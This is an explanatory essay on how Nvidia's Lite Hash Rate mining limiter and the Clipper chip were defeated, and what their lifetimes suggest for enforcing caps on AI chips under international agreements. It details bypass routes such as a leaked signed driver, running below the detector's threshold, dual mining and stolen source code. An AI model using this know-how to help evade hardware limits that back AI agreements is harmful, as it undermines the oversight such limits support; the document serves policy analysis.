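# How Nvidia's Mining Limiter and the Clipper Chip Were Defeated, and What That Suggests for Limits on AI Chips

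## What is a hardware limit against the owner, and why does its lifetime matter?

A usage limit is a rule that a device enforces on what its owner may do with it, such as a cap on its speed at some task or a licence requirement. Makers of phones and graphics cards sell devices with such limits, and researchers have proposed similar ones for the chips that train AI systems, partly to support international agreements on AI. These limits are hard to secure because they must resist the owner, who has physical control of the device. The owner can open it, swap its software, disconnect it from the internet and study it for months without anyone else knowing. Two such limits, in the Clipper chip and in Nvidia's graphics cards, were built almost thirty years apart, and both failed.

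In 2021 gamers struggled to buy graphics cards, partly because cryptocurrency miners wanted the same ones. *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, a post by Wuebbling on Nvidia's blog, announced that newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards would have a lower hash rate, the number of mining attempts a card makes per second. Nvidia named them Lite Hash Rate (LHR) cards. The limit roughly halved their Ethereum mining speed, and Nvidia hoped that miners would lose interest and gamers would notice no difference.

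The older limit is the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in 1993 to give telephone calls strong encryption that investigators could still decrypt. It relied on key escrow, in which a third party holds keys that can decrypt users' communications. Matt Blaze's retrospective *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* explains that two Clipper chips had to exchange a Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF) before they could communicate. The field contained an encrypted copy of the session key, the secret key for that call, and the government held the key that decrypted the copy.

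Most security measures, such as passwords, virus scanners and encrypted disks, protect the owner against outsiders, so the owner has every reason to keep them running. Schoen (2003), in *Trusted Computing*, an essay for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, called designs that treat the owner as a threat an exception in the history of computer security. Schoen was criticising a plan by Microsoft and hardware makers to add security circuits to PCs. One planned feature, remote attestation, would produce a certificate showing a distant party which software a PC was running. The certificate would reveal changes made by a virus as well as changes the owner had made on purpose. The same circuit can therefore protect or restrain the owner, depending on who receives the certificate and what they do with it.

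The attacker's starting point differs too. A network intruder usually begins with very little access, perhaps an unprivileged connection to a web server, and has to work inward. *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach* (Basile, De Sutter and colleagues, 2023) describes the opposite case, the "man at the end", who controls the whole machine and can run the protected program under debuggers and simulators at leisure. According to the paper, practical software protections against this attacker aim to delay the attack and make it cost more than it earns, rather than prevent it completely. Hardware can do better than software here, but it still makes more sense to ask how long a limit holds, and against whom, than whether anyone can break it.

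The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses "adversary" for anyone trying to get around a mechanism on a chip, including a company evading a regulation as well as a hostile state. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) found that commercial chips already contain much of the technology needed to enforce rules on a chip, but that makers do not typically design it to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware.

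### Where a limit can sit

The strongest limit is a missing circuit. If the maker leaves out the hardware for fast links between chips, the owner can't add it afterwards. The owner can only work around the gap by using more chips or rewriting the task to depend less on fast links. The drawback is that the circuit is missing for permitted tasks too.

A maker can instead build the full circuit and switch part of it off at the factory with eFuses, tiny elements that can change state only once. Some vendors, for example, use eFuses to permanently disable a chip's debugging port (Mandel, Choksi and colleagues, 2026, *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do*). An owner can't restore a blown fuse. But if another part of the chip reads the fuse and acts on it, an attacker can target that step. A well-timed disturbance to the clock or power supply can make the chip skip a security check. This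 takes equipment and skill, and sometimes the attacker has to repeat it on every device.

Firmware comes next. It is the software stored on the device that runs its basic functions. An owner can usually read it and often overwrite it, so makers design the chip to run only firmware that carries their valid cryptographic signature. To remove the limit, the owner then needs a flaw in the signature check, the maker's secret key, or an officially signed version that lacks the limit. Secret keys are sometimes exposed, as when researchers calculated the PlayStation 3's signing key from signatures that Sony had published. They could do this because Sony had reused a number that it should have chosen at random for each signature.

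The driver is the software on the host computer that lets programs use a graphics card. It is stored on the owner's disk, so the owner can choose which version to run and can edit it, unless a lower layer checks it. Sometimes a limit can be removed without editing the driver. According to Digital Trends' *Nvidia just took a big step toward fixing its nightmarish GPU supply*, Nvidia accidentally removed an earlier mining limit on the RTX 3060 by releasing a test driver without it.

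Finally, the limit can depend on permission from outside. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses offline licensing for AI chips, in which a chip stops working unless it holds a current signed licence. The owner can't forge a licence, but *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) lists two attacks the owner can try, which are reusing an old licence and running the work through parts of the chip that the licence check doesn't cover. Unlike with the other layers, the outsider can impose the restriction without acting, because the chip stops working if no new licences are issued.

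Real limits combine several of these layers, which helps only if the owner has to defeat all of them. The signature on the firmware protects very little if the driver controls the firmware's check. The layers also differ in how easily makers can repair them after a break. *Code Renewability for Native Software Protection* (2020) points out that a broken hardware defence is very hard, often impossible, to repair on devices already sold. Makers can repair firmware with an update, provided that the owner installs it and can't go back to the older version.

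### Signed firmware and rollback protection

Apple signs each version of the iPhone's operating system with a secret key, and the phone checks the signature before it runs the software. The check fails if any part of the software has been changed, so an owner or a thief can't install a modified system. But the check doesn't by itself stop anyone from installing last year's version, which has a known security hole and a valid signature.

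Rollback protection closes that route by stopping a device from running older software that is still validly signed. Apple's *Secure software updates* describes how the iPhone does it. Before an installation, the phone sends Apple's server a set of fingerprints of the software, its chip's unique number, and a fresh random number. If Apple still permits that version, the server signs a reply covering that software on that one phone. The chip's number prevents the approval from being used on another phone, and the random number prevents it from being reused later. To retire a version, Apple stops approving it. Apple released iOS 18.6 on 29 July 2025, and 9to5Mac's *Apple stops signing iOS 18.6, blocking downgrade from both iOS 18.6.X updates* (2025) reported on 22 August that users of newer versions could no longer return to it.

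A device can also block older software without a server. Android's *Use Verified Boot* describes phones that use tamper-evident storage to record the newest software version they have run, and that do not start older versions.

Apple presents all this as protection for the user, which it is, but it also works against the user. iDownloadBlog's *Apple unsigns iOS 18.3, ending firmware downgrades from newer iOS 18.3.1 release* recounts that owners have long gone back to older versions because those versions had holes that let them remove Apple's restrictions. For a time they could save an old approval and reuse it, which the random number is meant to prevent. In either design, rollback protection stops an owner from returning to an older version, but an owner who never updates still keeps the old version and its holes. To close this gap, CNAS's proposed AI chip would stop working without current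 firmware.

### Why lifetime matters for an AI agreement

Suppose several states agree not to train AI systems beyond some level, and their chips enforce a cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for agreements of this general kind. Five would restrict the speed of the links to or between chips, three would use firmware licensing, and two would cap the chips' rate or precision of calculation. These limits would be used alongside inspectors, cameras and, as a last resort, cutting the power to a whole facility, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider reliable. But cutting the power depends on the people who control it being willing to comply. A state that has decided to leave the agreement can send the inspectors home and keep the power on, and the cap on the chips may then be the only restraint left in the facility.

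Breakout time is the time a party needs to reach the forbidden capability after it decides to break the agreement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how to lengthen it as an open research question and gives drastic examples, such as dismantling data centres. A cap is a milder way to lengthen breakout time. A state that leaves the agreement must defeat the cap before it can do the forbidden work, so the time needed to defeat the cap adds to its breakout time.

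The value of the extra time depends on how quickly the other parties can detect the violation and respond to it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower, and shows that a response is useful only if the detection delay plus the response delay is shorter than the time the violator needs to catch up with the paused leader. The model doesn't include chip limits, but adding one is simple. If D is the detection time, L the response time, T the time the forbidden work takes on unrestricted chips, and X the time to defeat the cap, then the other parties need D + L < T without a cap and D + L < X + T with one.

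Suppose the work takes six months, detection takes five and the response takes three. Without a cap, the response comes two months too late. A cap that holds for three months extends breakout time to nine months, so the response arrives with a month to spare. The delay is worth most when it exceeds detection and response time combined. If the cap holds for nine months, for example, the others finish responding before the state has run a single chip at full speed.

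Even a shorter delay can be worthwhile. In Gan's model, evidence of cheating turns up at random, on average m times per month, so the chance of catching a violator within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). This chance depends only on the product of m and w, so if a cap doubled the window, the parties could halve their monitoring and deter cheating equally well. Windows shrink during a long pause because each side's stock of computing power keeps growing. In Gan's illustrative figures, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to under six after two years.

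This assumes that X counts in full, which may be wrong for two reasons. First, the others may notice nothing until the chips run at full speed. Detection then starts only after the cap has been defeated, so X appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out. Second, the state may have done the work in advance. A few engineers with a few chips could look for a bypass while the state was still complying with everything else, and on the day of departure the state would need only the time to apply it. A limit that survives for a year after release therefore doesn't guarantee a year's delay if the state has already owned the chips for three years.

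There is also a limit to how long a cap stays useful. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) observes that a state with its own chip industry could leave an agreement by resuming production of unrestricted chips, though this would be slow enough for others to react. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers this a serious problem for on-chip mechanisms in general over a span of years. Once a state can replace its capped chips with unrestricted ones, it gains little from defeating the cap, and a tougher cap would not slow it down.

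Nobody can yet estimate the value of X from a track record. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes enforcement built into AI hardware as early-stage research. The evidence has to come from other devices, and the word "defeated" has to be used carefully when describing them.

### Four clocks

People who say that a limit fell after so many months may have any of four events in mind:

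- First partial bypass: someone recovers part of what the limit withholds.
- First full bypass: someone recovers all of it, or very nearly.
- Public release of a usable tool: an owner without special skill can now do the same.
- Wide use: a large share of owners actually do.

A partial bypass can matter a good deal. If an owner has 10,000 chips capped at half speed, a trick that raises them to three-quarters speed adds as much computing power as 5,000 more capped chips would.

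After an expert defeats a limit, it has often taken a long time for other owners to do the same. Mandel and colleagues note that most owners who modified a device relied on an expert to package the work into a tool first. One such tool, which researchers presented in 2018, let people replace the firmware on cheap smart plugs over Wi-Fi, without opening them. Makers can respond at this stage with updates, which repeatedly broke community tools of this sort. AI is now shortening the delay. Mandel and colleagues report that on a test of reverse engineering unfamiliar programs, GPT-5.5 fully solved 4% of the cases, and four months later GPT-6 Astra solved 57%, at about $13.50 each. An owner with such a model may not need to wait for an expert's tool.

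A bypass can also exist privately before any of these events becomes public. Blaze, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, had a draft describing the Clipper chip's weakness by 20 May 1994. The US standards agency quoted from it in a press statement on 2 June (NIST, 1994). The draft became public only on 6 June, when Blaze (1994), in *Paper available via ftp*, told a mailing list where to download it. Blaze meant to publish, and it still took seventeen days. A mining firm or an intelligence agency with a working bypass would have good reason to keep it secret. Public dates are therefore upper limits on how long the first bypass took, and the lack of any public bypass is weak evidence that none exists.

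How to measure a limit's lifetime depends on the limit's purpose. Nvidia wanted to steer a market, so the main threat was a widely used bypass, and one that only a handful of experts could manage would have done it little harm. A state leaving an AI agreement has its own engineers and doesn't need a public tool. It needs one full bypass, or a good partial one, and then has to apply it to every chip it owns. This last step may be quick if the bypass is software. If each chip has to be opened and probed, the delay also depends on how many chips the state owns, which is why *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* mainly aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more.

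## How did Nvidia's mining limiter work?

Until September 2022, Ethereum miners earned newly issued coins by guessing numbers. A miner took a summary of the next block of transactions, added a number of their choosing, and ran both through a fixed calculation called Ethash. If the result fell below a target, the miner won the coins. Almost every attempt failed, so a miner's income depended on the number of attempts per second, and graphics cards could make tens of millions. An RTX 3090 earned about $15 a day in February 2021, according to *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021). Professional miners bought cards by the pallet, sometimes directly from distributors, and left few for shops. The Block's *Nvidia* (2021) put Ethereum miners' revenue for May 2021 at more than $2 billion.

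### Why Ethash needs fast memory

Ethereum's designers wanted to deny an advantage to chips built only for mining, so they made an algorithm that spends most of its effort on reading memory. Under Ethereum's specification, the miner first builds a large dataset. It started at about 1 gigabyte and grew by about 8 megabytes every 30,000 blocks, so by early 2021 it had passed 4 gigabytes. That fits in a gaming card's memory but not in the small, fast stores on the chip itself. Each attempt then goes as follows:

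1. The card hashes the block summary and the chosen number together, which gives a 64-byte seed.
2. The seed determines a position in the dataset, and the card reads 128 bytes from there.
3. The card mixes those bytes into a running value, which determines the next position. It repeats this until it has made 64 reads.
4. It hashes the seed with the final mixed value and compares the result with the target.

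Each mining attempt makes 64 reads of 128 bytes, or 8,192 bytes in total, from scattered places in memory. The card can't fetch this data in advance because each read's position depends on the read before it. Xilinx's *Ethash Kernel* documents a version for Xilinx's own chips that gets around the waiting by running a batch of attempts in parallel. Once enough attempts run at the same time, the limit is memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver per second.

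A miner could avoid storing the dataset by recomputing each piece from a much smaller cache, as people who only check a winning result do. But each 64-byte piece takes 256 cache lookups and each attempt uses 128 pieces, so the miner would make 32,768 lookups per attempt instead of 64 reads from the dataset.

Gaming cards suited mining because both mining and games need fast memory. In the figures Smith and Cutress collected, the $499 RTX 3070 mined at 62 MH/s and the $400 RTX 3060 Ti at 60 MH/s. The RTX 3070 has more processing cores, but the two cards have the same memory bandwidth.

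### What Nvidia announced

Nvidia announced the first limiter on 18 February 2021, a week before the RTX 3060 went on sale. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) said that the card's drivers would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by around 50%.

In the same post, Nvidia announced a separate line for miners, the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP). These cards had no display outputs, which improved airflow and let miners pack them more densely. Nvidia said the CMP cards did not meet GeForce specifications, so making them did not reduce the supply of GeForce cards for gamers.

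Besides getting cards to gamers, Nvidia had commercial reasons. When an earlier mining boom ended, miners sold their used cards to gamers, which hurt Nvidia's sales. The mining cards had no display outputs, so miners couldn't resell them to gamers, and Smith and Cutress therefore thought these cards would have a more lasting effect than the limiter. The cards weren't obviously attractive to miners, though. The fastest, the 90HX, made 86 MH/s at 320 watts, while an ordinary RTX 3080 made 98 MH/s at 224 watts and had a resale value. The Block reported that Nvidia still sold $155 million worth of mining cards in the first quarter of its 2022 fiscal year. Nobody knows how many gaming cards went to miners. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Gaming, Datacenter GPU Sales Set Records as Mining Craze Continues* quotes Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, as saying that the extent of the benefit from mining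 was "hard to determine".

Smith and Cutress at first thought the limiter was only in the driver. They expected it to fail quickly, because one hacked driver would remove the limit from every RTX 3060. Nvidia had also been shipping laptop versions of the card since late January, so hackers already had a driver without the limiter to start from.

The next day Nvidia's spokesman, Del Rizzo, replied to Smith on Twitter that the limiter was "not just a driver thing". He said a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the BIOS prevented its removal. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia* (2021) explained that this looked harder to beat because Nvidia had encrypted the video BIOS on its cards since the Turing generation, so owners could load another card's BIOS but couldn't edit one. An owner would have to write a BIOS from scratch or find a leaked one without the limiter, and then alter the driver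 to match.

Nvidia never published the details of the handshake, but the parts probably check one another and withhold full speed unless all of them are approved versions. If so, the handshake protected the limiter from owners who wanted to edit it, but not from Nvidia's own mistakes, such as releasing a test driver without the limit. It also could not help detect whether a program was mining, which was a separate task.

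### The versions

| Version | Cards | On sale |
|---|---|---|
| First | RTX 3060 | 25 February 2021 |
| Second | Later RTX 3060 cards; newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti; RTX 3080 Ti and 3070 Ti | From May 2021 |
| Third | RTX 3050 8 GB and RTX 3080 12 GB | Early 2022 |

The second version brought the LHR label, which Nvidia announced on 18 May 2021. The RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti had first been sold without the limiter, and Nvidia wanted buyers to know which version they were getting, so Wuebbling promised the label on the box and in shop listings. The RTX 3080 Ti and 3070 Ti, which followed in June, had the limiter but not the label, possibly because no unrestricted version of either existed. According to *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*, a post on the TechPowerUp forums, the updated limiter eventually covered the whole RTX 30 series except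 the RTX 3090 and the two cards with the third version. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022) reported that the third version also cut mining speed by about half.

Nvidia did not limit the cards it had already sold. Smith and Cutress pointed out that it had no real choice, because miners could keep using the old driver.

### What the limiter did to an RTX 3080 Ti

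2Miners (2021), a mining pool, tested two RTX 3080 Ti cards on a Windows machine. Just after the mining program started, it estimated about 116 MH/s per card. Two minutes later the rate had settled at about 64 MH/s, a cut of 45%. The higher figure is only a brief reading, but it is plausible because the unrestricted RTX 3090 reached 121 MH/s.

Each attempt reads 8,192 bytes, so a card reads about 950 gigabytes per second at 116 MH/s and about 524 at 64 MH/s. In a later test of the same cards, 2Miners found that the memory controller's load stayed at 66% while the limiter was active, so the card was leaving a good part of its memory bandwidth unused.

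A card limited this way could still make money. At the February rate of $15 a day for 121 MH/s, a card mining at 116 MH/s would have earned about $14 a day, and one mining at 64 MH/s about $8. The limited RTX 3080 Ti mined slightly faster than an unrestricted RTX 3070. The limiter therefore made the card a worse investment for miners, but it did not change what they would pay for unrestricted cards.

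### What miners found out about the detector

Since Nvidia didn't explain the detector, the best evidence comes from people who tested mining programs against it. In autumn 2021, 2Miners tried several programs designed to mine as fast as possible without triggering the limiter.

Once triggered, the limiter kept a card slow until the mining program paused or restarted. Under an early version of a program called GMiner, a card ran at about 78 MH/s for about three hours and then dropped to about 43. 2Miners advised users to set up a second program that would restart the miner after each drop. A later version of GMiner lifted the limit itself by pausing mining for about 30 seconds, after which the card returned to its earlier speed. A rival program, lolMiner, also paused the card to lift the limit.

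The chance of a lock rose with mining intensity. GMiner had a setting that users could raise for more speed or lower for fewer locks. At 10, the cards began locking and unlocking as soon as the program started. At 4, the program recorded eight such cycles in 26 hours. In an earlier version at −10, the cards ran a little slower, at about 74 MH/s, and one card, not always the same one, locked after 24 to 36 hours. Memory speed also affected locking. When 2Miners raised the memory clock slightly under lolMiner, one card locked constantly, while the other, of the same model, kept working.

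These results fit a detector that measures some feature of the card's activity and locks the card when the measurement crosses a threshold. If a program ran just below the threshold, small fluctuations would occasionally push it over. The results fit equally well with a detector that checks at random moments. Miners described a "probability" of locking, but that doesn't show that Nvidia built chance into the design.

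The drop to 43 MH/s suggests that the lock cut whatever speed the program was attempting by about 45%, rather than imposing a fixed ceiling. A limited card running an ordinary program reached 64 MH/s, but GMiner was already limiting its speed to 78 MH/s, and 78 × 64/116 is almost exactly 43. This is only one match, however, and a locked lolMiner run at about 50 MH/s fits less well.

Miners lost little working time when they triggered the detector. Eight 30-second pauses in 26 hours add up to four minutes, or about 0.3% of the total. The detector imposed no lasting penalty for repeated offences, and a miner could see within minutes whether a new setting had triggered it, so conditions were close to ideal for finding the threshold by trial and error.

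We can still only infer what the detector measured. One user in an AnandTech forum thread, *New Nvidia 3000-series GPU SKUs with "LHR*, had heard that it looked for large numbers of reads at random places in big arrays, but gave no source. This is plausible because such reads are Ethash's most distinctive feature, and it would explain why a faster memory clock caused more locks. But a detector that responded to some other sign of the hash rate would also explain those locks.

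Nvidia also never disclosed where the detection took place. Wuebbling attributed it to the drivers, while Tom's Hardware placed it in the video BIOS, and the handshake is consistent with either. It is unclear how the limiter slowed the card. Smith and Cutress could not tell whether the driver would lower the chip's frequency or run the work on only half of the hardware.

### The problem of recognising a workload

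Some limits don't need this kind of detector. For example, Intel stops owners of many of its processors from overclocking them (running them above their rated speed). In a comment on Smith and Cutress's article, Billy Tallis noted that hardware can measure overclocking directly, whereas working out what a program is for is "an entirely different kind of problem". He compared the limiter to an antivirus engine. The detector has to infer a program's purpose from the reads, writes and arithmetic that the graphics card performs.

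The limiter could miss mining that Nvidia would have liked to slow. Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7* reports that the YouTuber CryptoLeo tested an RTX 3060 on cryptocurrencies other than Ethereum before the card's release. It mined two of them at full speed, earning about $6.50 a day. The later limiter may have slowed more coins. Guru3D's *RTX 3080 Ti mining limiter also affects other cryptocurrencies* listed Ergo among the affected coins, but not Conflux or Ravencoin. That report relies on a single Facebook post, though 2Miners later measured a similar speed for Ravencoin on the same model.

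Del Rizzo argued in an email to Ars Technica, quoted in the forum thread *Nvidia will add anti-mining flags to the rest of its RTX 3000*, that Ethereum accounted for more than 90% of the rewards available to graphics cards. This is a fairly good defence. If the figure is right, all the other coins together paid less than a ninth as much as Ethereum, and $6.50 a day would not have lasted if many miners had switched to them.

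Disguised Ethereum mining was a greater threat. The network rejected any result that didn't come from the exact Ethash calculation, so every attempt had to make 64 memory reads. But miners could change how fast the attempts came, how they were spaced, and what other work the card did in between. If the detector relied on any of these, miners could adjust them until it no longer triggered.

Nvidia could have made the detector more sensitive, but that might have slowed work other than mining. Tom's Hardware named machine learning and cryptography as tasks that can look like mining. There is little sign that the limiter slowed such work. In October 2021 Puget Systems, a workstation builder, compared two RTX 3070 cards that differed only in whether they had the limiter. It tested them in video editing, rendering and photogrammetry (building 3D models from photographs). The card with the limiter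 was, if anything, slightly faster. Puget Systems tested only one pair of cards and no machine learning, so the result mainly shows that the detector was narrow enough not to slow ordinary creative work.

A narrow detector suited Nvidia because a false alarm would have slowed a card for one of the customers the limiter was meant to please, while a missed miner was still a paying customer. But it also left the developers of mining programs with little to disguise, and they had a strong incentive to look for a way around it because Ethereum was paying its miners $2 billion a month.

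## How was the mining limiter bypassed, and how long did it take?

Mining software developers took almost six months to recover part of the lost speed and more than fourteen months to recover all of it. Nvidia itself accidentally removed the limit from the RTX 3060 less than three weeks after the card went on sale.

### A false alarm and a leaked driver

In March 2021, gaming and cryptocurrency sites wrongly reported that Chinese miners had cracked the limiter. The reports came after an anonymous Twitter account posted a screenshot on 10 March of RTX 3060 cards mining at 45 MH/s, with the caption "Dammit Chinese mod". The limiter should have held the cards to about 25 MH/s. The Block's *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter* (2021) reports that none of the Chinese miners and pool operators The Block spoke to had seen a working bypass. Some hours after posting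 the screenshot, the account explained that people had misread it. The cards had been mining Conflux, a coin that the limiter didn't slow, and RTX 3060 cards still made only 25 MH/s on Ethereum.

Kristy-Leigh Minehan, a mining expert, told The Block that a bypass would require Nvidia's private key to sign both a modified driver and a modified video BIOS. She thought only an Nvidia employee could do it. She was right that the card would accept only a signed driver, but nobody had to steal a key, because Nvidia published a signed driver without the full limit that same week.

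Driver 470.05 was an early development version that Nvidia gave to developers and to Windows Insiders, who test unfinished versions of Windows. It lacked part of the code that slowed Ethereum mining (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). The hardware sites HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase noticed that their cards no longer slowed down, and TechPowerUp (2021) reported their results on 15 March. Notebookcheck gave the new speed as 45 to 50 MH/s, about the maximum for an RTX 3060.

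Nvidia said that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and removed it from its website, but other people already had copies and could share them. The card accepted the driver because it carried a genuine signature, and the driver had no expiry date, so miners could keep using it.

The handshake Nvidia had described would have accepted a genuine driver, so TechPowerUp's conclusion that the limiter must have been entirely in the driver doesn't follow.

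The leak helped small miners most. The leaked driver ran only on Windows, and industrial miners preferred Linux. Smith also noted that some of the driver's other checks still worked, including one on the width of the PCIe link, which connects the card to the motherboard. Miners often attach cards through adapters that use only one of the link's sixteen lanes, as 2Miners did in its test rigs. The driver probably still slowed cards connected that way, but it let a single card plugged directly into a home PC run at full speed.

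Since Nvidia couldn't recall the leaked driver, it changed the cards. Nvidia stated in the release notes for a later driver, 466.27, that it updated the limiter and that RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May would require that driver (quoted in Dexter, *Nvidia officially confirms hash rate limiter for graphics cards shipping from mid-May*). The reissued card had a new device ID, the number a driver uses to identify a model, so the leaked driver presumably did not recognise the card. TechPowerUp reported that the reissued card mined at about 21 MH/s from the start, whereas the original had started at 40 and then slowed.

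Owners of the original RTX 3060 could keep using the leaked driver until they needed a newer one. In a HardForum thread, *Does the NBMiner ethereum -LHR bypass only work with newer versions*, one owner described a card that had been mining at 50 MH/s. It fell to 26 MH/s after the owner added an RTX 3060 Ti, which needed a newer driver, to the same computer.

### Staying below the trigger

Miners' first success through their own efforts came on 15 August 2021, with version 39.0 of a mining program called NBMiner. The program left the limiter in place but avoided triggering it by running Ethash at a chosen fraction of the card's full speed, 68% by default. In its release notes, *NBMiner v39.0*, NebuTech advised users to start at the default because higher settings caused more locks, as they did with GMiner. Users could choose a different setting for each card.

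This worked because the limiter cut a card to around half its full speed once triggered, but didn't trigger until the card reached nearly 70%. A miner who stayed just below that threshold could keep the difference. 2Miners measured an RTX 3080 Ti mining Ethereum at 77 to 78 MH/s, which was 67% of the card's potential of 116 and about a fifth more than the 64 it reached under the limiter. TechRadar was right to call this a workaround rather than an unlock. The new mode worked on Windows and Linux and turned on automatically for the LHR cards that NBMiner recognised.

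According to NebuTech's *Releases*, a slightly later version of NBMiner turned this mode on by default for the original RTX 3060, except on computers running the leaked 470.05 driver, where the card presumably didn't need it. So NBMiner's developers still expected some users to have the driver five months or more after Nvidia withdrew it.

The next step was to use the capacity that Ethereum mining left idle. On 7 October 2021, the developers of T-Rex, a rival program, released a version that mined two currencies at once. It mined Ethereum at about 30% of the card's full speed, well below the trigger, and used about 70% of the card for a coin such as Ravencoin, Ergo or Conflux. A miner willing to be paid partly in another coin could therefore use nearly the whole card.

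HotHardware's *Crypto Miners Found A Clever Workaround To NVIDIA's GeForce Hashrate Limiter* explains that the workaround required the card to hold both coins' datasets in memory at the same time. For Ethereum with Ravencoin, the developer recommended at least 8 gigabytes on Linux and 10 on Windows, which ruled out many of the cheaper cards for Windows users.

2Miners tried the method on its two RTX 3080 Ti cards. With Ravencoin as the second coin, each card mined Ethereum at 34 to 35 MH/s, about 30% of its unlimited speed, and Ravencoin at 35 to 37 MH/s, about 65% of its speed when mining only that coin. Together, that is roughly 95% of the card's full mining capacity. The method worked less well with Ergo. The program started with Ethereum at 30% and lowered it over two hours to 22 or 23%, and 2Miners couldn't get it to run stably at a higher rate.

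The profitability of this bypass depends on the price of the second coin. 2Miners found that mining two coins could pay better than mining Ethereum alone, but only under certain conditions. T-Rex also had a mode for mining Ethereum alone, which reached about 85 MH/s, or 73%. NBMiner version 40.1 nearly matched it on 24 November, at 83 to 85 MH/s. After that, the method had little room for improvement. Three months of tuning by two competing teams had raised the recovered speed from 67% to 73%.

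### New drivers and a confident statement

Nvidia could respond by changing the detector in a new driver, and some drivers did undo the miners' gains. NBMiner's notes for version 39.0 said the new mode already failed under Windows driver 471.11. The effect wasn't consistent, though, because 2Miners got its 73% from T-Rex in October under a later driver, 471.68. Nvidia had made more progress by February 2022, when Tom's Hardware's *Utility Supposedly Restores Full Mining Performance on Nvidia GPUs* noted that recent drivers had brought the RTX 3080 Ti back down to around 60 MH/s.

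These changes affected only people who installed them. Miners whose programs ran well had no reason to update, and those who updated by mistake could usually reinstall the earlier version.

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, spoke at an investors' conference on 6 December 2021 (TechRadar, *Nvidia says more graphics cards will make it to gamers in 2022*). ForkLog's *Nvidia rules out full unlock of LHR GPUs for Ethereum mining* (2021) reports that she nonetheless told the conference that miners would not be able to unlock the cards completely. She argued that the limited cards worked only with Nvidia's own drivers, so large miners would buy specialised mining cards instead.

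Her premise was reasonable, but her conclusion held only if every one of those drivers properly enforced the limit on a computer the miner controlled, and Nvidia had already released one that didn't. The full unlock came 152 days after she spoke and ran on Nvidia's own drivers.

### A fake unlocker and a real theft

In February 2022 a developer calling himself Sergey announced "Nvidia RTX LHR v2 Unlocker", a tool whose first public version was due on the 26th. It would supposedly install a modified video BIOS and modified drivers. The promised speeds of up to 115 MH/s for an RTX 3080 Ti were believable. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's RTX 30-series ethereum mining limiter might've just gone up in smoke* at first treated the limiter as beaten. Tom's Hardware was more careful, pointing out that Nvidia supposedly protected both the firmware and the drivers with encryption.

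The tool was malware. On 23 February Tom's Hardware warned readers that the installer appeared to infect PowerShell, a part of Windows, and took down the links it had published to the file. PC Gamer's *That tool that was supposed to unlock the full hash rate* confirmed that the limiter was intact. This was the second false report of a crack in twelve months, after the Conflux screenshot. Both times, people believed a claimed speed before anyone had independently measured it. The reliable dates are those of bypasses that outsiders tested on Ethereum or a close copy of it.

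Days later the hacking group Lapsus$ said it had stolen about a terabyte of data from Nvidia. Nvidia confirmed the intruders had taken employee credentials and some proprietary information. The stolen data mattered for the limiter because it included source code for Nvidia's drivers. Lapsus$ released a 20-gigabyte archive and, according to the security firm Deepwatch, listed "Falcon, LHR, and such" among its contents. Falcon is a control and security processor in Nvidia's chips.

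Lapsus$ demanded that Nvidia remove the limiter from the whole RTX 30 series with a firmware update, and offered in return to hold back a folder of hardware files. It also advertised its own bypass, which it called "full LHR V2 (GA102-GA104)", according to HotHardware's *Hackers Threaten NVIDIA With 1TB Data Leak*. GA102 and GA104 are the chips in the RTX 3080 and 3070 families.

SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked* reported that the group had rebuilt the driver from source without the limiter and offered it first for $10, then for $1 million. It is unclear how a rebuilt driver would have passed the signature check, and nobody outside the group is known to have tested it.

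Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hacker Seeks $1 Million for LHR Ethereum Bypass* doubted that even a large mining company would pay, because free programs already recovered part of the speed and Ethereum was expected to end mining that year. The arithmetic supports this for most buyers. Tom's Hardware put the earnings of a full-speed RTX 3080 Ti at about $3.50 a day in February, so going from 73% to 100% of full speed would have added about 95 cents a day per card. A company with 10,000 such cards would have needed three and a half months to earn back the $1 million, assuming that the bypass worked and mining continued. A free bypass appeared sooner, after a little over two months.

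The group apparently never released its version. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* attributed this to the apparent arrest of its members. According to BeInCrypto's summary, a US government review of Lapsus$ reported that the FBI knew of no sales of stolen data by the group. The group could have sold the bypass privately, but there is no evidence that it did.

### The full unlock

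On 7 May 2022, NiceHash, a cryptocurrency mining company, announced that its QuickMiner program could fully unlock LHR cards. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022) reported the announcement the next day. The release was a test version for Windows and worked only for the Ethash mining algorithm. It worked on every limited card except the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, which had the third version of the limiter.

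| Card | Speed NiceHash expected after a full unlock |
|---|---|
| RTX 3060 | about 50 MH/s |
| RTX 3060 Ti | about 60 MH/s |
| RTX 3070 | about 60 MH/s |
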